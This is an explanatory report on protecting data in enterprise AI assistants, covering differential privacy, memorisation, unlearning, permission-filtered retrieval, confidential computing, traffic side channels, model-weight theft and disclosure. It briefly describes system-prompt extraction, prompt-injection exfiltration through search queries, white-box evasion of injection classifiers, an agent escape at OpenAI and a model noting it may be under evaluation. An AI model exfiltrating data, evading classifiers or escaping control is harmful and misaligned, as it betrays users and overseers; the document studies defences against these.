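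Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The smaller *ε* (epsilon) is, the more alike the two models must be. Suppose a model trained without the email about the bonus would guess the correct amount with a probability of 0.1 percent. If *ε* is 2, *e*² is about 7.4, so a model trained with the email can state the amount with a probability of at most about 0.74 percent, plus *δ*. If *ε* is 8, *e*⁸ is about 2,981 and the limit exceeds 100 percent, so the formula rules nothing out in this case. The real risk may be much lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

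The second number, *δ* (delta), allows for rare cases that exceed the first limit. A procedure that published each record in full with probability *δ*, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. Designers therefore want *δ* smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Ordinary training can't meet the definition. A model learns from a batch of examples by computing a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight so that the model predicts the examples better. An unusual record can produce a very large gradient, and nothing limits its effect. The standard private method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

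1. The software picks a batch at random, giving every record the same chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient *g* for each record.
3. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed length *C*, multiplying it by *C* / ‖*g*‖. If *C* is 1 and a gradient has length 5, the software divides every number in it by 5.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation *σC* to every number in the total.
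5. It divides the total by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

Clipping ensures that no record can shift the total by more than *C*, and the noise hides a shift of that size. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, combines the small privacy losses from all the steps into the final *ε* and *δ*. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers anything anyone later does with the weights. It also notes that the method protects against an attacker who holds the weights, while most deployed models reveal only their output, so a developer may add more noise than it needs.

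### VaultGemma and its accuracy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives an *ε* of at most 2.0 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so *δ* is slightly above 1 divided by the number of sequences. The definition alone would allow one or two sequences to be fully exposed, although the noise in DP-SGD doesn't fail in that all-or-nothing way.

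Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, because the software adds the same amount of noise to a larger total. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch for 100,000 steps. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without privacy. The table compares the result with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

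| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. It trails Gemma 3 most in general knowledge, where it scores less than a third as high.

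In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) looked at what the model writes in place of the missing facts. They had models write encyclopedia articles, split the text into single claims and checked each against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though the articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. So VaultGemma fills the gaps in what it learned with false statements rather than just omitting those facts, probably because the noise spreads probability from the right word to many wrong ones.

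The researchers also tried to teach invented facts to the smallest GPT-2 model. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When *ε* was 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma learned some facts at *ε* = 2, so the number of repetitions a model needs to learn a fact must depend on the scale of training as well as on *ε*.

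Google does not appear to have released a larger successor. Its later work includes private fine-tuning, the subject of Sinha's talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026). Private fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the original model memorised stays in its weights. The model also learns little new information from it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 articles and tested it on AI topics too recent for its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent, but with private fine-tuning at *ε* = 8 the share was 31.6 percent.

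This weakness might even help the email assistant, because the company wants the model to learn its style, which recurs in thousands of messages, but not the bonus, which appears in one. If the company must fine-tune on mail, private fine-tuning is worth trying, as long as the assistant gets its facts from a searchable store.

### A secret in many sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. This follows from the definition, because comparing a training set that contains *k* copies of a secret with one that contains none means applying the limit *k* times, which multiplies *ε* by *k*. At *ε* = 2, three copies raise the limit in the bonus example from 0.74 percent to about 40 percent. Four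 copies give the same multiplier as *ε* = 8, so the limit no longer restricts anything.

Google sampled some documents in its own training data as many as seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A long contract also fills several sequences, any of which may name the same customer.

Google tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training text and detected no memorisation, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that such samples contain few repeated passages, so they tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the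 same data as VaultGemma. This doesn't contradict VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which was never meant to cover repeated text. The researchers also didn't test comparable unseen text, so the model may have predicted some of the passages without having memorised them. They also asked for people's contact details 200 times and got real ones twice, but they caution that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation.

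A larger unit of protection would help. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it is clear whose data it is. In a mailbox, one unit could be everything an employee wrote, so a secret she repeated in fifty messages would count only once. But if ten colleagues discuss a planned merger, the secret is in ten units, and the company would have to keep the whole discussion out of training to protect it.

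### Deduplication, filtering and unlearning

Most developers use easier measures that come without a guarantee. One is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. The studies summarised in *FictionalQA* found that careful deduplication reduces memorisation and often improves the model as well, so there is little reason to skip it. The company could start by stripping quoted messages from its email threads. Software that looks for identical passages will still miss a secret that is repeated in different words.

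Another measure is to leave some tokens of each passage out of the training objective, so that the model is never trained to reproduce the passage in full. This method, called "Goldfish loss", was used to train Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (2025) reports no detectable verbatim memorisation of test passages that appeared up to 128 times in training. This is a strong result against copying, but a model can still learn a fact from an incomplete sentence.

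Filters for personal data can remove recognisable items such as phone numbers and account numbers, but they can't reliably find a sentence such as "Maria is leaving in May, but don't tell her team." Google applied the same filtering to VaultGemma as to Gemma 2, and Gemma 2 still memorised detectable amounts of text.

Unlearning tries to remove chosen material from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, usually by further training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. Ideally, the result would match a model that never saw the material, but the material often remains. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reports that models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the models to four bits per weight raised the figure to 83 percent, probably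 because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding reversed the changes. In a 2025 position paper, Thaker and colleagues also showed that harmless changes to the questions in popular unlearning tests could bring back supposedly forgotten information.

A company that receives a legal request to delete someone's mail therefore shouldn't rely on unlearning alone. Retraining from a version that was not trained on the mail removes it for certain. This is practical for a small fine-tuned addition but rarely for a whole model.

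### Checking permissions before the search

None of these measures protects a document that the system places in the context, because the model can read it there. Suppose a junior employee asks the assistant what is planned for her department next year. The assistant's search service can read every file in the company, so it retrieves the best match, a redundancy plan that only the directors may open. The standing instructions tell the model to reveal only what the employee is cleared to see.

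By then, the model has to keep a secret from the person it is supposed to help. She might talk it into quoting the plan. Even if it refuses, the refusal reveals that a relevant secret exists. The plan can also influence an answer that looks harmless, such as advice not to order new desks. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise limiting each search to the user's own permissions and filtering the results before they enter the model's context.

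The company could build the search as follows:

1. The software takes the employee's identity from her login, never from the conversation, where she could claim to be a director.
2. It searches only passages from files that she may open, using the access rights stored in the index.
3. It checks each result against the file system's current permissions, in case someone has withdrawn her access since the last update of the index.
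4. It puts the remaining passages in the context.

The software should remove forbidden matches before it ranks the results. If it picked the ten best matches first and then removed the forbidden ones, an unusually short list would give the user a hint about what was missing.

The redundancy plan never reaches the model, so no question can extract it from the context. The same rule has to cover everything the system stores from earlier requests. If the system saves an answer it gave a director to speed up similar questions, it must not reuse that answer for someone with fewer access rights. Programming errors can also mix up users. In March 2023, a bug in a software library that ChatGPT used for temporary storage let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

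Permission checks reproduce any mistakes in the permissions. Many companies have confidential files that someone accidentally shared with all staff, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. A good search assistant will find them, so the company should review widely shared folders before it switches the assistant on. The checks also don't control where a permitted file goes afterwards, which is what the data labels are for.

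### What belongs in the system prompt

The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, is in the context for every request, so any user can try to extract it. Evertz and colleagues showed that telling a model to protect a secret isn't enough. In their tests, older models revealed a secret key from their instructions. A filter that blocks exact copies of the prompt will miss a translation or a summary. Users can also infer many instructions from the assistant's behavior.

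The safest approach is to write the prompt as if the company were going to publish it. Such a prompt can include instructions about tone or how to format a meeting summary, because disclosing them would do no harm, but it should not contain passwords, as Natanzi and Tang advise. If the prompt lets the assistant offer discounts of up to 20 percent, a customer who learns this will ask for 20 percent. The company could instead have the assistant request a quote from a pricing program that applies the limit and returns only that customer's price.

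Access rules also belong outside the prompt. Putting "never discuss Project Heron with anyone outside the legal department" in the prompt reveals the project's name to anyone who extracts it, and doesn't stop the model from discussing the project. If the company restricts the project's files to the legal department and leaves the name out of the prompt, the assistant has nothing to reveal to anyone else.

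## How can prompts and weights stay secret while the model runs?

Permission checks keep the redundancy plan away from a junior employee. But when a director asks the assistant about the plan, the system puts the plan's text into the context, and the computer running the model, which often belongs to another company, has to read it.

Ordinary encryption protects a company's files on disk and its connection to the model, so someone who steals the disk or taps the cable can't read the data. But the server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. The prompt is then readable in the memory of the main processor and of the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. Staff at the model service may be able to read it there or find it later in a log. The cloud company that rents out the machine may also be able to read it through its hypervisor, the program that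 divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. An intruder who takes over the systems of the model service or the cloud company has the same access.

### One private request, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's own operator is meant to be unable to read. On current servers it is usually a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which software it is running. The steps below follow Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, applied to the director's question:

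1. **Start-up.** The processor hashes the software as it loads. The resulting fingerprint is called a measurement.
2. **Attestation.** The director's device sends a random number. The protected machine creates a new pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the random number and the machine's public key.
3. **Checks.** The device traces the signature back to the chip maker's root key, which is built into the app. It confirms that the software is an approved version and that the random number is its own, since an attacker could otherwise replay an old report.
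4. **Key release.** Only now does the device agree on an encryption key with the machine. Because the report covers the machine's public key, no other computer can take its place.
5. **Encrypted prompt.** The device encrypts the question and the passages from the plan. The computers that relay them see only scrambled data.
6. **Computation.** The machine decrypts the prompt inside its protected memory. It has already checked the GPU's own attestation, and it sends data to the GPU through an encrypted channel.
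7. **Deletion.** The machine encrypts the answer, returns it and discards the prompt, the answer and all intermediate results.

Attestation shows which program is running, but the hardware doesn't force that program to discard the data. Somebody has to examine the program to confirm that it does.

### How a public log exposes a special version

An operator that wanted to read one director's prompts could write a version of the software that saves a copy of them, run it on genuine hardware and present a truthful attestation. A device that accepted any software signed by the operator would connect to it.

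A public log makes it hard for the operator to secretly run a version that copies prompts. The operator has to submit the hash of every version to a log that only allows additions, and a user's device won't send data to a version without proof that it is in the log. Researchers who watch the log will see each new entry and can ask for the program behind it. If the operator publishes the program, researchers can check it for code that copies prompts. If the operator refuses, they have reason for suspicion. The log can't stop the operator from running a bad version, but the entry for that version can't be removed later.

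The operator must also be unable to choose which machine serves which person, or it could attack only the machine that serves its target. Private services hide the user's identity from the system that assigns requests, usually by sending the traffic through another company's relay. An attacker would then have to compromise many machines to be likely to catch one person's prompts, which increases the chance of discovery.

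The hashes in the log show that the software changed, but not how. Unless researchers can repeat the build from source code, they have to analyse the finished program, which takes much longer. The log's keeper could also certify an entry without showing it to the public. To guard against this, many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single value. Two observers can compare their values to find out whether they have been shown different logs.

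### Three services compared

Apple, Google and WhatsApp run the best-documented private AI services. All three serve phone users, but a company that wants a private assistant faces the same design choices.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device checks | That the server attests to software on Apple's public list | That the server can use a key that Google reserves for servers it has verified | The chip's attestation, proof of logging, expiry dates and a list of withdrawn versions |
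| What is public | Every production version of the software; also a ledger of the Google Cloud hardware | Hashes of the server programs | Hashes of programs, models and prompts; eligible researchers can get the programs |
| What users must still trust | Apple's approval of software; the chip makers | Google as an organisation, including its chips | AMD and NVIDIA, Meta's physical security, Cloudflare's log |
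| Change by 2026 | Extension to Google's data centres | Google has promised outside inspection of attestations | Checks on GPUs, a log of authorised machines, private AI chats |

Apple introduced its service in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Willison (2024) was most impressed by the promise that devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. The security company Trail of Bits praised the design in *PCC* (2024) but objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. Apple could produce the signatures itself, so they offer little assurance to someone who distrusts the company.

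In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), every component that could leak user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key that all later checks depend on. This partly answers the objection, since one vendor's key is no longer enough to verify a server. The service also keeps attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, and it frequently restarts the software that runs the model. However, Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also said that the full set of protections would arrive only gradually during the summer preview.

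Google's service, announced in November 2025, requires the most trust in its operator. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that nobody but the user can see the data, "including Google". Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) of the security company NCC Group reviewed the design for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, and concluded more narrowly that it gives strong protection against a rogue employee. They explain that the phone holds a fixed public key, and that an internal Google service lets a server use the matching private key only after another internal service has accepted the server's attestation. Google as a whole could therefore copy the prompts if it decided to approve a modified server. The reviewers considered some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also builds the chips that run the model.

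Google publishes the hashes of its server programs, but at the time of the review, auditors needed access to internal Google systems to check them. So only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether someone had tampered with the service. Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The review took 100 working days and listed eleven findings, none rated above medium risk. It did not cover the AMD-based protected computers that much of the design depends on.

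WhatsApp's service lets the phone check the most for itself. The app has AMD's root key and the log's public key built in, and it verifies the attestation without relying on Meta's judgement. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, a Trail of Bits report that Meta commissioned, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing. They also reported 28 findings. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 and partly fixed 4, including 2 of the 8 most serious.

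One finding was that the software didn't verify the GPU's attestation. Another was that the processor's attestation showed that the chip was a genuine AMD one, but not that it was in one of Meta's own machines. Meta now says it checks the GPU and shuts the machine down if the check fails, and that it logs the identities of authorised machines.

Outsiders still can't check everything. Hess and colleagues found that nobody could rebuild the published software from public source code. Models and system prompts appear in the log only as hashes, so a researcher can see that Meta has changed a prompt but can't read the new one. Cloudflare keeps the log as a simple list without a Merkle tree, as Meta acknowledges, so users have to trust Cloudflare to show everyone the same entries. If a security fix is under embargo, Meta may also withhold the affected software from researchers, typically for up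 to 90 days.

The hardware doesn't control what the model sends out. In its threat model, Meta says prompt injection can't expose messages to outsiders because features built on the service don't share data with anyone. But the same paper describes an optional web search. The model writes a query based on the conversation and sends it in readable form to Meta and then to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, partly because of prompt injection. Five queries could still carry 500 characters, enough for several passwords. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. If the company's assistant ran in the same kind of environment, it would still need a reference monitor to check every outgoing message.

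### What confidential computing costs

Confidential computing, which means running programs inside trusted execution environments, is now fast enough for ordinary use. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that turning it on in NVIDIA's H100 GPU reduced language model throughput by 4 to 8 percent. The loss shrank as prompts grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, so it is smallest when the GPU does a lot of computation on little data.

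Meta notes that when a model is too large for one H100-generation GPU, the GPUs sharing it exchange data over an unencrypted link, and that their memory is unencrypted too. It considers interception difficult because of the speeds involved and the way the memory is packaged. The newer Blackwell generation, which NVIDIA supplies for Apple's service on Google Cloud, can encrypt the link. According to NVIDIA's own figure, throughput is nearly the same with protection on or off.

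Two other methods avoid trusting the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a server can take the encrypted forms of *a* and *b* and produce the encrypted forms of *a* + *b* and *a* × *b* without learning either number. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the server returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. Some steps in a language model aren't sums or products, so the server has to approximate them with long chains of additions and multiplications. Each operation is also far slower on encrypted numbers than on ordinary ones.

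Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers. Suppose an employee's salary is 52 (in thousands). Her device picks a random number, say 31, sends it to the first server and sends the remainder, 21, to the second. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so that neither share reveals anything about the salary. If the model has to multiply the salary by a known weight *w*, each server multiplies its own share, and the results still add up to the right answer:

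*w* × 31 + *w* × 21 = *w* × 52

The servers must exchange messages to multiply or compare two secret numbers, and a language model needs an enormous number of these steps. The secret is safe only as long as the servers' owners don't combine their shares.

| Method | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) | Language models on an H100 | 4 to 8 percent less throughput |
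| Homomorphic encryption (THOR, 2024) | One pass of BERT-base, a small model, over 128 tokens | 10.4 minutes on one GPU |
| Homomorphic encryption (Cachemir, 2026) | One new token from Llama 3 8B | Just under 100 seconds on a GPU |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA, 2023) | One new token from LLaMA 7B | About 5 minutes |

At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token reply to an email would take more than five and a half hours. The same model on an unprotected GPU generates it in a few seconds. Anderson and colleagues judged both methods infeasible for running modern models for the foreseeable future. Cachemir's result is a large improvement on earlier work, but it used a model that is small by current standards. Both methods are already practical for small calculations, such as creating a digital signature.

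### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers reported three attacks that require physical access to a server. Battering RAM exposed data in the protected memory of Intel processors and defeated attestation on AMD ones. WireTap exposed an attestation key from an older type of Intel server. TEE.fail exposed secret keys on current Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys. A stolen attestation key is especially serious because its holder can sign a report that makes an unprotected computer look like a protected one. TEE.fail showed that a stolen key could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

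Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Hess and colleagues had pointed out the same limit in AMD's design before the attacks became public. They recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers and records of who has held each chip.

The attacks weaken the technology's central promise that users needn't trust the people who run the data centre, though they don't give a remote hacker access to a cloud company's servers. They also show why it matters whose machine a chip is in. If a device accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can extract the key from a server he bought and use it to impersonate the service, provided he can also divert the traffic. Meta's log of authorised machines and Apple's hardware ledger are meant to exclude such chips, and Apple's second root of trust should make one stolen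 key insufficient. A company choosing a host for its assistant should ask for these measures as well as ask which processor the host uses.

Software on the same server can sometimes learn secrets too, by observing how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Meta notes that AMD leaves software developers to defend against some of these attacks. Hess and colleagues warned that such attacks could reveal users' text while the WhatsApp software was splitting it into tokens.

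### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can't read a conversation may still work out its topic. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, a weakness in services that send each answer piece by piece as the model writes it. An internet provider or anyone else who can watch the connection can see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. The researchers could often use classifiers to determine from this information alone whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering.

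"Whisper Leak: A Side-Channel Attack on Large Language Models" tested whether an eavesdropper could identify a conversation's topic from the size and timing of encrypted packets. The tests covered 28 models and simulated 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For many of the models, a classifier could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. It didn't recover any text, but the topic alone could do harm if it showed that a company's lawyers had begun asking about insolvency.

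OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded with countermeasures such as adding meaningless text of random length to each piece. The researchers tested three kinds of countermeasure, and each reduced the leak without removing it.

Trusted execution environments don't help here, because the leak occurs on the network. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service didn't pad its messages, so an observer could infer the length of a request and its answer. They advised padding for especially sensitive uses. If an email's arrival triggers a summary, timing can also show when the email arrived. Google itself might match requests to users by their timing, though it replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult. The company's assistant could avoid much of the problem by sending each summary in one piece, padded to one of a few standard lengths, although employees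 would wait slightly longer for the first word.

### Model weights as the second secret

The developer also has a secret on the same server, the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying, remove its safeguards by further training and search it for memorised data. Every server that answers requests needs a copy, so the developer can't keep the weights locked away.

Attestation can also protect the weights. The developer sends the cloud host an encrypted copy, and the developer's key service checks the server's attestation before releasing the decryption key. The host can then run the model but isn't supposed to be able to copy it. A company could protect a model fine-tuned on its own mail in the same way.

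The usual yardstick for this kind of security comes from the research institute RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
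| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing while the model runs. They judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

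Limiting how fast data can leave the data centre slows the theft of a model's weights, because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the data centre can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief using the entire connection would need about 11.6 days to copy the weights out, and staff would probably notice. A copy compressed to half the size would take half as long.

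This works less well for a service with many users. If the service writes a million tokens per second at about four bytes each, it has to send out four megabytes per second just to deliver its answers. A thief who could hide the weights in that stream would need only about three days to steal them. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a trusted server recompute a sample of the answers and flag words that the model was unlikely to have produced. In their tests, this slowed such a theft by a factor of more than 200.

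Developers describe their own security in different terms, which makes it difficult to compare them:

- Anthropic activated a standard called ASL-3 in May 2025. It includes more than 100 controls, among them limits on outbound data and a requirement that a second person approve access to weights. It is meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that target the company or sophisticated insiders, so it seems to fall short of RAND's SL3 in at least one respect.
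- Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its safety framework recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- xAI said in 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

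When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement on SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as an example of a requirement that one company may be unable to meet alone. A state that makes stealing a particular model a priority would therefore probably succeed. The July 2026 escape at OpenAI showed that developers also have to treat their own agents as possible insider threats.

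## What should be disclosed about a system, and how can outsiders check it?

A company that rents a model can't inspect weights that its supplier keeps secret, so it has to judge the model from what the supplier discloses and what it can check for itself. Disclosure can cover four things, and different people need each of them.

| What outsiders can see | Who needs it | For what decision |
|---|---|---|
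| The design: components, permissions and security policy | The company's security staff; outside reviewers | Whether to connect the assistant to the mail server |
| How the developer made the model, and its test results | Buyers; regulators | Which model to use, and for which tasks |
| The record of what the system did | The employee; incident investigators | Whether to reverse an action, and who has to answer for it |
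| The model's written reasoning | People who monitor the agent; investigators | Whether to stop the agent, and whether a failure was a mistake or the result of an attack |

One kind of disclosure can't replace another. An investigator can't use excellent test results to find out why three contracts left the company on Tuesday, nor can a buyer use a complete log of that day to judge whether the next version of the model will be safer.

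### The dispute over openness

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy steals it, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system", and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design applies the same idea to computers.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that AI developers should learn from this tradition. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make attacks harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and if the developer hides the design, fewer people look for the flaw and other developers repeat it.

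Public competitions for new encryption methods support Hall and colleagues' case for openness. NIST requires entrants to publish full descriptions of their methods. In 2022, while one leading candidate, SIKE, was still under review, two researchers broke its weakest version in about an hour on a single processor core. But openness only helps if people study what is disclosed and developers fix the problems they find. Hall and colleagues also want AI developers to state which threats their safeguards do not cover, as security engineers do in a threat model.

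The best argument against openness is that a learned safeguard, such as a classifier that looks for injections, has no small secret that its developer can change. A cipher can be public because its secrecy lies in a key of perhaps 256 bits, which its users can replace if it leaks. The classifier's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights. An attacker who has them can run the classifier privately, calculate which changes to a text make it less likely to be flagged, and try a million variants unnoticed. Villa and colleagues call this a white-box attack, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access to one model can also help an attacker against others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that attack text they had optimised on open models often worked on closed ones.

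The developer has to retrain the model, which takes time, may only make the attack succeed less often, and doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Disclosure may therefore help attackers before a fix exists, and nobody knows a complete fix for prompt injection.

This is a good reason to withhold working attacks and a classifier's weights for a while, but a weaker reason to withhold the safeguard's purpose, test methods or failure rate. A buyer needs to know whether a safeguard would stop working once attackers understood it.

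The analogy with cryptography also fails because cryptographers define exactly what an algorithm must do and what counts as breaking it. They can often prove that a break would require solving a well-studied hard problem. Villa and colleagues point out that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for a general AI system. If an employee asks when her next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct but useless. Without an exact definition of failure, reviewers can find many faults in a model but can't prove that none remain.

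The analogy does hold for the parts of the assistant that are ordinary software with small secrets, such as the reference monitor. For the injection classifier, the company could publish the test results, show the weights and successful attacks to vetted testers, and release the attacks once a control outside the model blocks the harm.

### System cards and transparency scores

A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it on the day of release. The cards contain much that buyers could not learn otherwise, including results that embarrass the developer. Developers may also revise them after release. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured evaluation. The card's change log lists these revisions, but a buyer who saved the first version would have the wrong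 health scores.

The developer chooses what to include, and usually writes little about training data. OpenAI said it trained o3 and o4-mini on public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this description no points for disclosing how the company acquired its data. The Astra card is even vaguer, mentioning only "diverse datasets" and filtering.

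That report is part of an annual scoring exercise. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could respond to their scores.

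The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the models' use and effects. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorised answers.

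The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of progress, but they also made the index harder and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The total score is also a poor guide to security, because a company earns the point for measures against model theft by describing them, even if they are weak.

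Outsiders can test a model with downloadable weights as much as they like, but without information about its training data, they can't trace a suspicious behaviour to the documents that caused it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Outside testers and their terms of access

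Independent testing gives buyers more than the developer's own claims, but the developer usually controls the testers' access. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without some safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can consider them when judging its findings.

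Outside testers also often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. According to OpenAI, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

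Outside testers gained more access to OpenAI's systems in November 2026, when the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the testers may see source code, training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this access but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

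OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed on September 29. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor's report will be more useful to outsiders if the developer can't edit it before publication.

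### Reporting flaws without being sued

Developers learn of many flaws from outsiders who find and report them. The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Some developers also run bug bounties, which pay for reports.

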